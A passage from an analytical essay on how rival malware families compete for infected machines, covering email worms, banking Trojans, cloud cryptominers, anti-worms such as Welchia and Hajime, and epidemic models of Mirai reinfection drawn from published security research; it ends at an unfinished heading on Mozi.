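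At its peak, Netsky.D was in one of every 19 emails that the filtering company MessageLabs checked, according to eWeek's *Beating the Bagle, Netsky Plague* (2004), and the company said it had intercepted more than 1.5 million copies. These figures count emails, and one infected computer can send a great many, so a worm that sends more mail will look bigger even if it never removes a rival. The reports do not give the number of computers that Bagle or MyDoom lost to Netsky. Krebs on Security (2010), which misdates the quarrel to 2005, reports that it sharply increased the volume of threats from both sides. If so, the contest between Netsky and Bagle made both worms more common, at least for a time, rather than causing one to displace the other.

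The 2004 episode is good evidence of how quickly worm authors worked. Nine versions of one worm appeared in less than a week, and a version of MyDoom escaped Netsky's removal routine. This was rapid adaptation, but people did the adapting, after reading each other's code. Email worms also had no easy way to lock rivals out. They got in when a user opened an attachment, which shutting down a network service does not prevent, so an evicted rival could return when the user opened another infected attachment.

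### SpyEye and Zeus

Later malware also removed its rivals. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *SpyEye continues battle of the botnets*, the Srizbi worm uninstalled spam malware in 2007 that came from the people who distributed the Storm botnet. The best-known case after that involved Zeus and SpyEye, two toolkits for stealing bank logins. Zeus dominated the market when SpyEye went on sale on Russian forums in late December 2009.

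SpyEye and Zeus were kits for building Trojans, programs that pass for something harmless or install themselves unseen and, unlike worms, do not copy themselves to other computers. A criminal who bought a kit had to build a Trojan with it and then find a way to infect victims. SpyEye and Zeus still competed for computers, and their customers multiplied, but one infected computer did not produce the next. This case therefore has no offspring on which selection could act as it did on Code Red.

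Symantec's *SpyEye Bot versus Zeus Bot* (4 February 2010) described "Kill Zeus", a new option in version 1.0.7 of the SpyEye Trojan. The buyer could switch it on when building the Trojan, and it supposedly deleted Zeus from any computer where SpyEye found it. Symantec had "yet to substantiate" the claim and was seeing little SpyEye activity at the time. A later analysis by the security company SonicWall lists the removal of Zeus among SpyEye's features from that version on. Neither company gives a figure for Zeus infections removed.

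SpyEye could also profit from sharing a computer with Zeus. It intercepted the Windows function that Zeus used to send stolen data home, so it could copy whatever Zeus sent. This gave SpyEye's operator a reason to leave Zeus running instead of evicting it, a relationship that Crandall and colleagues would call parasitism.

Much of the competition was over price. Krebs on Security reported in April 2010 that SpyEye cost $500, against about $4,000 for the older version of Zeus and double that for the new one. SpyEye's author also ran banner ads mocking the competition. In October of that year, Krebs on Security found that the two authors planned to stop developing Zeus and merge it with SpyEye, and researchers began to see hybrid versions about three months later. The rivalry thus ended when the developers joined forces, and there is no sign in the record that the kill feature decided it.

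### Miners on cloud servers

Cryptocurrency mining gives operators a stronger reason to evict rivals. A miner is a program that does calculations in return for digital coins, and its earnings depend on how much processor time it gets. Two miners on one server reduce each other's income as long as both are running, whereas a botnet that floods websites needs its devices only now and then.

Sanmillan's *Technical Analysis* (2019), written for the security company Intezer, reported in May that a group called Pacha was going to great lengths to disrupt a rival, Rocke, on cloud servers. Pacha had been infecting Linux servers since September 2018. According to Intezer's *War on the Cloud* (2019), Pacha's miner used many techniques to disable or remove other miners. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, issued a memo on the rivalry the same month, but the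 memo drew on public reports and so is not independent confirmation.

None of these reports includes the number of servers Rocke lost. The closest figure comes from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that 28.1% of the cloud environments it surveyed connected at least once to a known Rocke control server between December 2018 and 16 June 2019. Rocke was evidently widespread during the months when Pacha was removing its miners. However, a single percentage for the whole period cannot show whether Rocke was shrinking. An environment may also contain many servers, so Pacha could have taken most of them without changing the percentage.

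Trend Micro's study comes closest to measuring eviction. It followed five groups that were infecting cloud servers in 2021. Two of them, Kinsing and 8220, got in through holes in Oracle's WebLogic server software. On what Trend Micro presents as a typical day, they repeatedly took control of one server from each other. Kinsing then changed its malware so that rivals' kill scripts could hardly find it. After that, 8220 broke into a Kinsing-held server seven times within a few days but never lasted longer than 13 minutes.

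8220 held the server seven times for at most 13 minutes each, or about an hour and a half in total. If "a few days" means three, that is no more than about 2% of the time. 8220 lost by a wide margin, though this was measured on only one server.

Kinsing arrived first and won without locking out 8220, which got in seven times. Kinsing's malware regularly fetched new instructions from its operator, and each update gave it another chance to remove whatever had arrived since. An earlier infection that updates this way can also be the latest to act, which removes the advantage of arriving last. Kinsing also survived by hiding, because 8220's script could not remove a program it failed to recognise.

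Although 8220 did badly on a contested server, it was still one of the two largest groups across all servers, probably because new vulnerabilities let it into servers where Kinsing was absent. From January to August 2021, Trend Micro counted more than 2,000 contacts a month from infected machines for 8220 and the same for Kinsing, excluding repeats. Activity by 8220 was about ten times its 2020 level and spiked whenever the group began using a new vulnerability. Trend Micro does not say exactly when the seven break-ins happened, so they may postdate these counts, and the comparison is only suggestive.

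The other three groups handled rivals in different ways:

- Outlaw had a kill script like everyone else but rarely needed it, because it mostly guessed SSH passwords and so reached other machines. Its script also removed older versions of Outlaw's own malware, which made eviction a way to install updates.
- Kek Security shared targets with Kinsing and 8220 but seldom removed either. Trend Micro suspects that it had other goals than mining.
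- TeamTNT was the most openly hostile. It seems at first to have sought out servers that Kinsing had already infected, it left notes offering victims a free clean-up, and some of its campaigns aimed to take down as many rival miners as possible.

TeamTNT was also small. In an average month it produced about as much activity as Kinsing did in a day, and in November 2021 it announced that it was closing down. Aggression towards rivals was not associated with size in this sample, but five groups are too few to support a rule, and they also differed in skill and in the number of vulnerabilities they could exploit. Kinsing, which could exploit the most, added an attack on the widely used Log4j software within two days of the flaw becoming public.

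### A worm aimed at one rival

Some new malware still evicts rivals in 2026. On 28 April, researchers at the security company SentinelOne found a script, which they named PCPJack, that first looks for and deletes the tools of a criminal group called TeamPCP. TeamPCP had become notorious in February, when it compromised Trivy, a program that developers use to check software for security holes, and through it other software, including LiteLLM, a library that passes requests to AI language models.

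SentinelOne's *PCPJack* describes a worm that steals passwords and access keys from cloud servers and uses them, together with known vulnerabilities, to reach more machines. Each new machine downloads the code from storage that the operator controls, so the operator can change what later infections receive, as with Mirai's loader. The script evicts rivals but apparently does not lock them out, since none of the steps SentinelOne lists closes the hole it came through.

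PCPJack removes only TeamPCP's software, though many other groups steal from the same cloud servers and a worm built to have a machine to itself would remove their software too. It deletes TeamPCP's miners even though it has no miner of its own that would need the processor time. The researchers wondered at first whether someone was cleaning up TeamPCP's infections out of goodwill, until they saw the code that steals credentials. They then suggested that a former TeamPCP member was responsible, because PCPJack's targets resemble TeamPCP's in December 2025, but they have no evidence of who it is. Whoever it was chose this rival, probably for reasons other than competition for machines.

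When PCPJack sends stolen data to its operator, it includes a field labelled "PCP replaced", which records whether it removed TeamPCP from that machine. None of the earlier reports describe a field like this. It lets the operator count evictions, a measurement missing from almost every other case, but SentinelOne gives no total.

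## Worms written to remove or patch against other worms

SentinelOne's researchers at first suspected that PCPJack was written with good intentions. That would not have been new, because people have been writing anti-worms since at least 2001. On the device, an anti-worm behaves much like malware that removes rivals and locks them out, and it is hard to check whether its author means well. Its effect on the device pool depends on how it gets in and whether it permanently closes the security hole.

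### Cheese, Code Green and CRclean

In early 2001 a worm called Lion attacked Linux servers through a hole in BIND, software that translates internet names into addresses. It stole passwords, installed hidden hacking tools and opened a back door that let anyone control the server without a password. Reports of Lion grew from mid-February, according to *Exploitation of BIND Vulnerabilities* by CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to attacks. Around 14 May the Korean emergency team found another worm, Cheese, which got in through that back door. Lee's *Cheese Worm* (2001) reproduces a note from the worm's code in which its author denied malicious intent and claimed to "try and do some good".

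Cheese deleted the settings that opened back doors like Lion's, according to CERT/CC's *The "cheese" Worm* (2001). It then scanned blocks of addresses for more servers with the same back doors and copied itself to them without a loader. Kevin Houle of CERT/CC called the repair "very simplistic" and expected it to fail on some servers, according to Computerworld's *New worm tries to fix infected Linux systems*. Cheese left the hole in BIND open, so Lion could return, and it did nothing about stolen passwords. One administrator complained about its scanning on the mailing list where Lee posted, and said his firewall logs "went insane" overnight.

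The Cheese worm could only infect servers that already had a back door, so each successful repair left it one fewer server to infect. Crandall and colleagues would call it a predator. The number of servers it reached is unknown.

Code Red prompted two more anti-worms. On 1 September 2001 someone posted the code of one, Code Green, to the security mailing list Bugtraq for readers to assemble themselves. According to LinuxSecurity's *Automatic Patching*, its author, Herbert HexXer, refused responsibility for any damage it caused. Another post contained the second, CRclean, which its author, Markus Kern, had deliberately broken. Neither seems to have spread. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) says that nobody released CRclean, and *White Worms Don't Work* (Weaver and Ellis, 2006) lists Code Green among anti-worms that were written, separately from those that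 were released.

Kern's CRclean did not scan for targets. It was designed to wait on a machine until a copy of CodeRedII probed it, then attack the machine the probe came from, remove CodeRedII and install itself there. If every machine probes random addresses at the same rate, an infected machine finds a cleaned one as often as the cleaned one would have found it by scanning. So once CodeRedII had infected the pool of vulnerable machines, CRclean could have spread as fast as a scanning anti-worm without adding search traffic, and its spread would have slowed as CodeRedII disappeared. It could not have reached vulnerable machines that CodeRedII had missed.

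Weaver and colleagues mention websites that used the back door CodeRedII left on its victims to send infected machines commands to switch off their web server software and restart. The sites did not copy themselves, so they were not anti-worms, but their operators were willing to disable an owner's web server to deal with the infection, much as BrickerBot later disabled whole devices.

### Welchia against Blaster

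Blaster surfaced in the week of 11 August 2003 and spread between Windows computers. On 18 August, Microsoft recorded a new worm, Welchia, also called Nachi. It used the same hole as Blaster and a second one in Microsoft's web server software. According to Symantec's description, reported by ITWeb, Welchia then deleted Blaster's program file, tried to fetch and install Microsoft's official patch, and restarted the computer. Smarter MSP, a blog for IT service companies, says that Welchia would delete itself from 1 January 2004.

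Welchia, a worm written to remove Blaster, disrupted networks far more than Blaster did. It looked for new victims by sending pings, short messages used to check whether a machine is switched on. Weaver and Ellis blame the disruption on a faulty scanner, which sent pings at a high rate and did not slow down when the network became congested. Blaster had scanned slowly, with ordinary connection requests.

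The US Navy and Marine Corps had the worst documented trouble. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported that web services nearly stopped on 50,000 of their computers. The Navy had spent weeks testing the patch and was about to install it when Welchia got in. Captain Chris Christopher, quoted in Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003), called the result "an unintentional denial-of-service attack". A Navy spokeswoman told IT World Canada that the worm had affected only the unclassified part of the network.

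Welchia also infected the State Department. ESJ's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003) reported that on 23 September the system for checking visa applicants stopped for nine hours and no American visa could be issued anywhere. Welchia seems to have caused the outage only indirectly. In IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*, a spokeswoman attributed the outage entirely to the department's own precautions and said the infection itself had slowed email.

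Smarter MSP says that Blaster had not infected the Navy. If so, Welchia infected Navy computers that had never had Blaster. Unlike Cheese, Welchia did not need a rival to be there first, since it came in through the original hole and could infect any unpatched computer. In the model above, it was an ordinary competitor with both eviction and lockout.

Weaver and Ellis deny that Welchia was benevolent. It opened a back door, and they think it patched computers to prevent double infection and to remove a competitor that made the computers unstable. Their explanation seems the better one, though it doesn't easily explain why Welchia had an expiry date. ESJ reports hundreds of thousands of infected computers, but none of these accounts gives the number that Welchia patched or the number on which it found Blaster.

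### Wifatch and Hajime

Linux.Wifatch, a later anti-worm, spread in 2014 and 2015 to home routers and similar devices through weak Telnet passwords. It removed other malware, switched off Telnet and left a message advising the owner to change the password.

Hajime appeared in 2016, at about the same time as Mirai, and infected many of the same devices. *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, a 2019 conference paper by Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, provides the best measurements of it. Hajime launched no attacks during the study, and its author claimed, in a message sent to every infected device, to be securing devices. Whether Hajime counts as an anti-worm depends partly on whether that claim is true.

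Hajime has two parts. One scans random addresses and breaks into devices, and the other keeps the botnet in touch with its operator. Infected devices find one another through the public directory of the file-sharing network BitTorrent, which is spread across its users' computers, so there is no control server for the police to seize. At midnight UTC each infected device looks up a signed file that lists the current versions of the program, then downloads anything new from other infected devices.

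A device infected with Hajime passes its own copy of the program to the next victim, at least in the router attack that the researchers examined most closely, whereas Mirai relies on a loader. Inheritance is therefore more direct in Hajime than in Mirai, but updates reduce its importance. The researchers found that a new version of the communication part replaced the old one on nearly every device within about a day. Any difference between copies would disappear at the next update, so selection has little to act on within Hajime, though it can still act between Hajime and other families.

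When Hajime infects a device, it blocks four network ports, presumably to prevent reinfection. These include the ports for Telnet and for the router management service that a Mirai variant attacked in November 2016. Herwig and colleagues describe no routine for killing rivals. Hajime also doesn't repair the weak password or faulty software that let it in, and until March 2018 a reboot removed the program and left the device vulnerable again.

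#### Size and turnover

Each infected device generates a key for its encrypted connections. The researchers collected these keys by contacting the devices directly, and used them to count devices because the keys are more stable than internet addresses. From 26 January 2018 they counted about 40,000 active devices at a time, and the number barely changed for two months. On 24 March, at 15:10 UTC, the operator published an update that could break into MikroTik routers using a method from leaked CIA hacking tools. On 8 May he added an exploit for a vulnerability in another make of router, ten days after its discoverers had made it public.

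| When (2018, UTC) | Average or peak number of active devices |
|---|---|
| Last hour of 24 March | 42,674 |
| First hour of 25 March | 71,026 |
| Start of 26 March | 93,467 |
| 31 hours after the update of 8 May | 95,746 |
| 31 May | 42,042 |

The first jump in Hajime's size came at midnight because that is when infected devices check for updates. Among identifiable devices, MikroTik's share rose from 0.79% the day before the update to 80.29% the day after. The new infection method quickly gave Hajime many more devices, but by the end of May the total was back where it had started.

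Hajime repeatedly lost devices and reinfected them. The median infection lasted 5.6 hours during ten quiet days in March and 6.9 hours during a similar period in April. Over four months the researchers saw 10.5 million different keys, or about 84,000 new ones a day. For much of the study, that daily figure was roughly twice the number of devices active at any moment. A device generates a new key each time Hajime reinfects it, so most of these keys must come from devices that had been infected before. Updates that force a new key account for perhaps a tenth of them.

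Reboots don't fully explain how long Hajime infections lasted. An earlier study had found that home routers restart about once a day in developing countries and once a month in developed ones. If reboots were ending the infections, those in the United States should have lasted longer than those in India or Brazil, but they were generally shorter. Something else was removing Hajime or breaking contact with it.

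Nearly three quarters of the devices infected by Hajime used one type of MIPS processor. Brazil had about half of all infections, and almost 40% of the keys came from a single Brazilian provider. Most infected devices in the United States used a second type of processor, and most in China used a third type. Hajime's methods of entry depended on the processor, so a new method could multiply infections in one country without affecting another. Within ten hours of Hajime's MikroTik update, the hourly count of infected devices in Russia rose from about 500 to nearly 6,000, while the count in South Korea hardly changed.

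#### Hajime and Mirai

Herwig and colleagues could compare Mirai and Hajime because both attacked the router management service. A device that is immune to this attack mistakes part of it for a domain name and tries to look it up. Because no such name exists, the query goes to the root servers at the top of the internet's naming system. The researchers sampled a fifth of the queries reaching one of the 13 root servers. They could tell the two families apart because Hajime's attack contained the attacking device's own address, while Mirai's usually contained the name of a server.

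Between November 2016 and April 2018, researchers recorded 125 million attempts to exploit the security hole, 96.6% from Hajime and 3.3% from Mirai. Hajime made about 30 times as many attempts as Mirai, even though it started using the hole a month later.

This is poor evidence that Hajime was winning, because it counts failed attacks on immune devices and doesn't directly measure which worm held the vulnerable ones. Hajime also kept using the hole until at least the spring of 2017, while Mirai's big wave had faded by mid-December. The researchers' counts of infected devices don't settle the question either, because the study didn't count both families across all their methods at the same time. Mirai had about 100,000 devices in February 2017, and Hajime had about 40,000 a year later.

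Lockout could not have settled the contest permanently, because a reboot removed either family from a device and left it open to whichever reached it first. A botnet that scans more, because it is larger or its devices probe faster, reaches more rebooted devices first. Hajime therefore had to stay large and keep scanning to protect any devices.

### BrickerBot

BrickerBot, which appeared in 2017, broke into the same kind of badly protected devices and damaged them until they stopped working. This keeps Mirai out more reliably than blocking a port, but the owner loses the device. A disabled device cannot infect others, so a program that destroys every device it enters has an R0 of zero, and its operator must attack from other machines. BrickerBot could reduce the number of devices available to every rival, but selection could not favour it because it left no copies behind.

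### Patching shrinks the pool for everyone

Eviction moves a device from one variant to another, but patching removes it from the devices that can be infected by any variant that needs the same security hole, including the variant that patched it. The model from the first section shows how much difference this makes.

Suppose first that a worm does not patch. Devices it loses become free again, so with F as the free fraction of the pool and I as the infected fraction,

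dI/dt = bFI − dI, where F = 1 − I

The infected fraction settles at 1 − d/b, or 1 − 1/R0, where b is the daily rate at which an infected device infects others and d is the daily rate at which infected devices are lost. A device carrying the slower variant from the first section infects 0.4 others a day and stays infected for ten days, which gives R0 = 4. That variant would hold 75% of the pool indefinitely, because lost devices would catch it again. Hajime stayed flat at 40,000 devices while losing tens of thousands a day, which looks like such a balance.

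Now suppose the worm patches every device it enters. A device it loses does not become free again, so F can only fall:

dF/dt = −bFI

dI/dt = bFI − dI

Epidemiologists use these equations for diseases that leave lasting immunity. The fraction z of the pool that the anti-worm reaches before it dies out satisfies z = 1 − e^(−R0·z). For R0 = 4, z is 98%, which leaves only 2% of the pool vulnerable. If a later worm needed the same hole and had the same R0, each infected device would infect only 0.08 others on average. The later worm would need an R0 above 50 to spread.

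Selection between two worms that use the same hole should not remove the habit of patching it, because the loss of free devices affects both worms equally. In the formula for s, a smaller F shrinks the term (b₁ − b₂)F without changing its sign, while only the worm that installed the patch gains a device that no rival can take. This advantage makes Welchia's patch easier to understand, whatever its author intended. Weaver and Ellis say that attackers normally close the hole they came through, and they had heard of attackers patching unrelated holes as well.

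### What happens when the anti-worm starts late

Patching helps little if the other worm has already infected the machines. Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) proposed a way to turn a captured worm into an anti-worm that removes the original from infected machines. They simulated it against Code Red, Blaster and Slammer and reported that it could be effective, with limitations. Weaver and Ellis ran their own simulation and reached the opposite conclusion.

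Weaver and Ellis treat the contest between a malicious worm and an anti-worm as a race for uninfected machines. In their simulation, the malicious worm spreads among 300,000 vulnerable machines, and each copy sends 200 probes a second to random addresses. Once it has infected a set share of the machines, an anti-worm starts from one machine. Both worms spread at the same speed because the attacker could also use any trick that made the anti-worm faster.

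With these numbers, b is 0.014 per second, so each copy infects a new machine every 72 seconds. Because both worms grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays what it was when the anti-worm was released. If the malicious worm has infected n machines by then, the anti-worm ends up with about one machine in n + 1.

| Malicious worm's share at release | Machines infected | Time since it started | Share the anti-worm saves |
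|---|---|---|---|
| Released together | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 30 | 4 minutes | 3% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 7 minutes | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3,000 | 10 minutes | 0.03% |
| 10% | 30,000 | 12 minutes | 0.003% |

The simulation results are consistent with this. Over 100 runs at the 0.01% setting, the anti-worm saved less than 3% of the machines in the median run, and it had a negligible effect at the later settings.

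By this reckoning, Welchia and Cheese should have achieved nothing, since Welchia came a week after Blaster and Cheese about three months after the first reports of Lion. Both spread anyway, because neither was limited to uninfected machines. If an anti-worm can enter infected machines as easily as free ones, the delay hardly matters. For example, if the malicious worm has already infected all 300,000 machines when the anti-worm starts on one of them, F is zero, s equals the anti-worm's e (0.014 a second), and the anti-worm is on half the machines after 15 minutes.

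So the result depends mainly on whether the earlier worm left its victims open to attack. Weaver and Ellis argue separately that an anti-worm can displace an established worm only if the anti-worm's author knows another hole, the earlier worm has a flaw, or the earlier worm's author doesn't care about losing machines. The cases here fit, since Cheese used the back door that Lion had left, CRclean relied on CodeRedII leaving its victims vulnerable, and Welchia could use a second hole as well as the one Blaster used.

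Their point also counts against Castaneda and colleagues' choice of test worms, though it may not rule them out. Slammer made the program it attacked stop responding to further attacks, and so did Blaster on Windows 2000. An anti-worm built from either could not have entered those machines, at least until a restart. Later malware normally closes its entry route on purpose, as Mirai did.

### Objections and replies

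Breaking into other people's computers is a crime in most countries whatever the purpose, and Weaver and Ellis note that it is a felony in the United States. Permission from one government would not make a worm legal everywhere, because worms cross borders and the law of each infected computer's country applies. Weaver and Ellis also warn that a country could treat serious damage as an act of war.

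Weaver and Ellis also doubt that anyone could test an anti-worm properly, especially in the few minutes their simulation allows. A patch may need a restart, and restarting a critical computer can do more harm than the infection. Launching an anti-worm automatically would avoid the delay, but the best worm detectors of the time raised a false alarm slightly more than once a day. Each false alarm could have released an anti-worm when there was no worm to stop.

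Some defenders replied that an anti-worm could stay inside its owner's network. One proposal, called "nematodes", would let it infect only machines that carried a permission token, or only addresses on an approved map. Weaver and Ellis answer that anybody able to put a token on a machine can install a patch-management program there instead, which updates only the machines that run it, without having to search for them. They add that an approved map could fail if a laptop carried the worm into someone else's network that used the same private addresses. *HP Writes Good Worm?* (Seltzer, 2004) describes a more cautious tool that Hewlett-Packard tried in 2004, which searched an organisation's own network, much as a worm would, for machines that broke its security policy.

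Another argument for these worms is that many owners never patch their machines. LinuxSecurity interprets Code Green and CRclean as an attempt to force patches on them. The argument is weak for offices, because an administrator can install the patch, and the Navy was about to do so when Welchia arrived.

The case for a protective worm is much stronger for cameras and home routers. Weaver and Ellis propose patch management for networks that somebody controls, but few households have anyone to run it. Herwig and colleagues call patching all of these devices extremely challenging because there are so many makes and vulnerabilities. But some can be patched lawfully, as when Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers in 2016. Hajime, which spread without permission, left the underlying faults in place and typically lost a device within hours. Its update system could have delivered an attack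 as easily as a new port block, so the owners of tens of thousands of devices were unknowingly relying on a stranger's good faith.

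## Reboots, reinfection and persistence

Because Mirai runs only in memory, a restart clears it and reopens Telnet, which Mirai had blocked. The factory password is unchanged, so any variant with that password on its list can log in. *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* (Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual cure as restarting the device and changing its password, but few owners know they need to do either.

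In the model from the first section, restarts raise the loss rate d and return devices to the free fraction F. A variant's gains and losses then depend on how long its infections last and how quickly it reinfects the devices it has lost.

### Dating each infection

Griffioen and Doerr (2020) measured both in *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, which is also a chapter of Griffioen's thesis, *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022). For six weeks in early 2018, they ran 7,500 honeypots in home, cloud and company networks, each imitating a device with Telnet open. The honeypots recorded 300 million login attempts from about 200,000 infected devices.

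After trying a password, a copy of Mirai sends a test phrase containing a name, which people who reuse the code usually change. Griffioen and Doerr used these names to sort the attackers into 39 variants. The largest, MIORI, turned up on 75,249 devices, and the original Mirai on 62,235.

Griffioen and Doerr used a weakness in Mirai's random number generator to find out when each infection began. Mirai's seeds vary, unlike the fixed seeds of Code Red version 1, but they depend mostly on when the copy started. A seed could in principle contain 94 bits of randomness but in practice has about 32, so a computer can try every possibility in a tenth of a second. The seed that reproduces the observed probes gives the copy's starting time. Each copy also keeps two values in its probes constant until it stops running, which distinguishes successive infections of the same device. They counted an infection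 as over when its probes stopped for longer than chance would explain.

The honeypots and telescope had good coverage, since a large network operator's traffic records showed only 2.9% more addresses guessing Telnet passwords. Of all the sources attacking Telnet, 87% carried Mirai's signature, but the results would miss a variant whose author had rewritten the scanning code.

### Short infections and quick returns

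| Measurement (early 2018) | Result |
|---|---|
| New infections per day | 27,182 |
| Infections that ended per day | 26,757 |
| Average length of an infection on a router | 12 hours |
| Average time until a lost device was infected again | 33 hours |
| The same, when the same variant returned | 1.5 hours |
| New infections on devices infected before | 88.5% |
| Devices that changed variant at least once | about 28,000 of 204,000 |
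| Devices with two or more variants at once | 8.9% |

If the daily rate held for all six weeks, there were about 1.1 million infections on about 204,000 devices, an average of between five and six per device. Most of Mirai's infections at this stage were of devices that it or related malware had infected before.

Infection durations varied widely. The standard deviation for routers was 89 hours, so a minority of long infections probably pulled the average up, and most ended in less than 12 hours. Hajime's median of about six hours is similar.

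Herwig and colleagues found that ordinary reboots did not fully explain why Hajime kept losing devices. Griffioen and Doerr suspect that Mirai's variants often crash the devices they infect. At one internet provider, infections by MIORI lasted 106 minutes on average and those by a variant called MASUTA 32 minutes, while Hajime's lasted nine times the average for that provider. Devices there dropped out and were reinfected at different times, whereas a power cut or an organised clean-up would have ended the infections together.

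This makes d partly a trait of the code, so selection can act on it. Since R0 is the infection rate multiplied by the length of an infection, MASUTA would have had to infect devices at that provider 3.3 times as fast as MIORI to have the same R0.

#### Who gets the device next

After a reboot, the same variant usually came back. Infected devices report the passwords that work, so the operator has a list of devices to return to. Griffioen and Doerr suspect that some operators also notice when a device stops contacting the control server and reinstall the malware immediately. The average return time of 1.5 hours fits this explanation, but they concede that nobody can prove it through outside observation.

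An operator with a list of reported passwords can keep control of a device through many reboots, even though the malware survives none of them, because the list is stored on the operator's server. Every descendant of Mirai inherits the code that reports passwords, but the list belongs to the operator and grows with the size of the botnet.

Variants without a device on their lists have to find it by scanning, and size helps here too. Larger botnets took over lost devices sooner, with a correlation of −0.5 between a botnet's size and the time it needed. This explains about a quarter of the difference between variants, not half as Griffioen and Doerr say, because the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation.

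A rival variant can also get into an infected device without a reboot. Some devices run Telnet on port 2323 instead of the usual 23. Mirai searches for both but closes only 23, so a rival can still enter through 2323. Most of Mirai's descendants have the same mistake, which explains many of the devices with several variants at once. Griffioen and Doerr found MIORI on 5,680 devices that also had other variants, and JOSHO on 3,726. They found no rivals running beside MASUTA or SORA, where the mistake had apparently been fixed. Although MASUTA kept rivals out, it was bad at staying on a device, at least at one provider.

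The 28,000 devices that changed variant include both kinds of change. They make up about 14% of the total, a modest turnover for malware that loses most of its devices every day.

The Mirai family lasted for years despite these short infections. Noroozian and colleagues followed it at 342 internet providers in 83 countries from January 2016 to May 2020, and it was still among the dominant families at the end. More than three quarters of the providers had reduced the number of customer connections with Telnet or FTP open to the internet, but the study found no significant effect on Mirai infections. Providers in the top quarter for reducing other malware on cameras, routers and similar devices had 48% fewer Mirai infections than those in the bottom quarter. This suggests removing infections faster worked better than closing ports, though the study could only measure the providers' efforts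 indirectly.

### What the operator's loader adds

Griffioen and Doerr conclude that Mirai would die out if loaders did not keep supplying it with devices. Whether this is true depends on which of a loader's functions is meant.

A loader's installations count towards a variant's own spread when infected devices found the targets. A loader can also install the malware on devices the operator listed in advance, as probably happened on Mirai's first day in August 2016. Those installations would happen even if no infected device scanned for others.

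There is fairly good evidence that operators did this in 2018. Thousands of devices scanning at random should produce a steady stream of new infections, but the hourly counts for individual variants jumped suddenly, especially for smaller ones such as Cult, MASUTA and OWARI. Griffioen and Doerr attribute the jumps to loaders and reboots. They could also recognise the loaders directly, because a loader gave the right password on its first attempt while an infected device had to guess. Most of the loaders stayed in use for the whole study.

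Their numerical estimate is much weaker evidence. From the balance of new and ended infections, they put Mirai's R0 at 1.0033, just above the threshold of 1 at which a worm can sustain itself. But any botnet of steady size has a ratio of new to ended infections close to 1, however infectious it is. A worm with an R0 of 4 that has filled 75% of its pool replaces each lost infection with one new one, because three quarters of the devices it reaches are already infected. The figure of 1.0033 shows that the population was stable. R0 in the sense used here, with all other devices free, could have been much higher.

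A later experiment in Griffioen's thesis also makes such a low R0 hard to believe. In 2021 he and Doerr ran a single tarpit, a server that poses as a vulnerable device and keeps its attackers waiting. It tied up 48% of all devices infected with Mirai and cut password guessing across the internet by about half. If R0 were 1.0033, that should have pushed the worm well below the epidemic threshold. Yet their measurements and simulations suggest that containing it would take a few thousand tarpits.

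#### The size of a botnet that depends on its loader

A botnet that cannot sustain itself still settles at a definite size if its loader keeps working. Suppose the loader adds L devices a day from the operator's own list, each infected device infects b others a day, and a fraction d of the infected devices drops out each day. Here b is the rate actually achieved in a crowded pool (bF in the earlier model), and it is smaller than d. If I is now the number of infected devices,

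dI/dt = L + bI − dI

The botnet stops growing when the right-hand side is zero, which gives

I = L/(d − b)

With L = 1,000 a day, d = 1 and b = 0.5, the botnet settles at 2,000 devices. Each device that the loader adds infects half a device on average before it drops out, that half infects a quarter, and so on, for a total of two infections including the first. If the loader stops, the botnet halves every 1.4 days.

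Suppose that two operators run identical code, but one loader adds 3,000 devices a day and the other 1,000. The botnets settle at 6,000 and 2,000 devices, so the first has a 75% share without any advantage in its code. An operator could also double a botnet of 2,000 devices by changing the code to lower d from 1 to 0.75. The device count would be the same whether the operator improved the code this way or doubled the number of devices the loader adds each day.

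If an operator's loader quickly reinfects a fraction q of lost devices, the loss rate in the formula falls to roughly d(1 − q). With d = 1 and b = 0.5, recovering 40% of lost devices raises the botnet from 2,000 to 10,000 devices, and at 50% it no longer needs any other supply. A variant that looks self-sustaining may therefore depend on its operator's list of devices to reinfect.

In the extreme case, a botnet's devices infect no others, so b is zero and the size is L/d. Kimwolf was close to this, and BadBox 2.0 seems to have been too. BadBox 2.0 reached more than 10 million uncertified Android devices in 2025, according to Barracuda's *Top threat trends of the 2025 botnet landscape* (2026). Its malware was already on the devices when people bought them or arrived in a required update during set-up, so sales of infected devices took the place of the loader.

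### Fast spread against staying power

Malware that survives reboots has a lower d, but it may spread more slowly, for example if its installation method works on fewer devices. Suppose that each device infected with variant A infects four others a day when the pool is free, and that A loses each device after a day on average. Each device infected with variant B infects only one other a day, but B loses a fifth of its devices daily. Neither variant can evict the other, and neither has a loader.

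| | Infection rate b | Loss rate d | Growth rate r in a free pool | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Variant A** | 4 a day | 1 a day | 3 a day | 4 |
| **Variant B** | 1 a day | 0.2 a day | 0.8 a day | 5 |

A wins the outbreak easily, since it gains on B at s = 2.2 a day. It then settles where new infections balance losses, with a quarter of the pool free. At that point B's growth rate is

r = 1 × 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 a day

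A's growth rate is zero, so B gains on it at 0.05 a day. A needs a quarter of the pool free to replace its losses, while B needs only a fifth. As B spreads, the free fraction falls below a quarter and A begins to shrink. In general, a newcomer that cannot evict an established rival can invade only if its R0 is higher.

B takes over slowly. If each variant starts on one device in a pool of 300,000, A has about 225,000 devices after a week and B has about 30. B's share reaches 1% after 93 days, 50% after 175 days and 99% after 209 days. Anyone who surveyed the pool in the first three months would conclude that A had won.

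A's operator has plenty of chances to respond in half a year. The operator could release a new version that spreads faster or evicts B, or keep the same code and reinfect lost devices from a list. Recovering a quarter of them would cut A's loss rate to 0.75 and raise its R0 to 5.3, and B could no longer invade. The quick returns that Griffioen and Doerr measured suggest that operators of Mirai variants could do at least this much. Persistence in the code is therefore most clearly an advantage against a rival whose operator is no longer active.

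### Mozi after its developers' arrest

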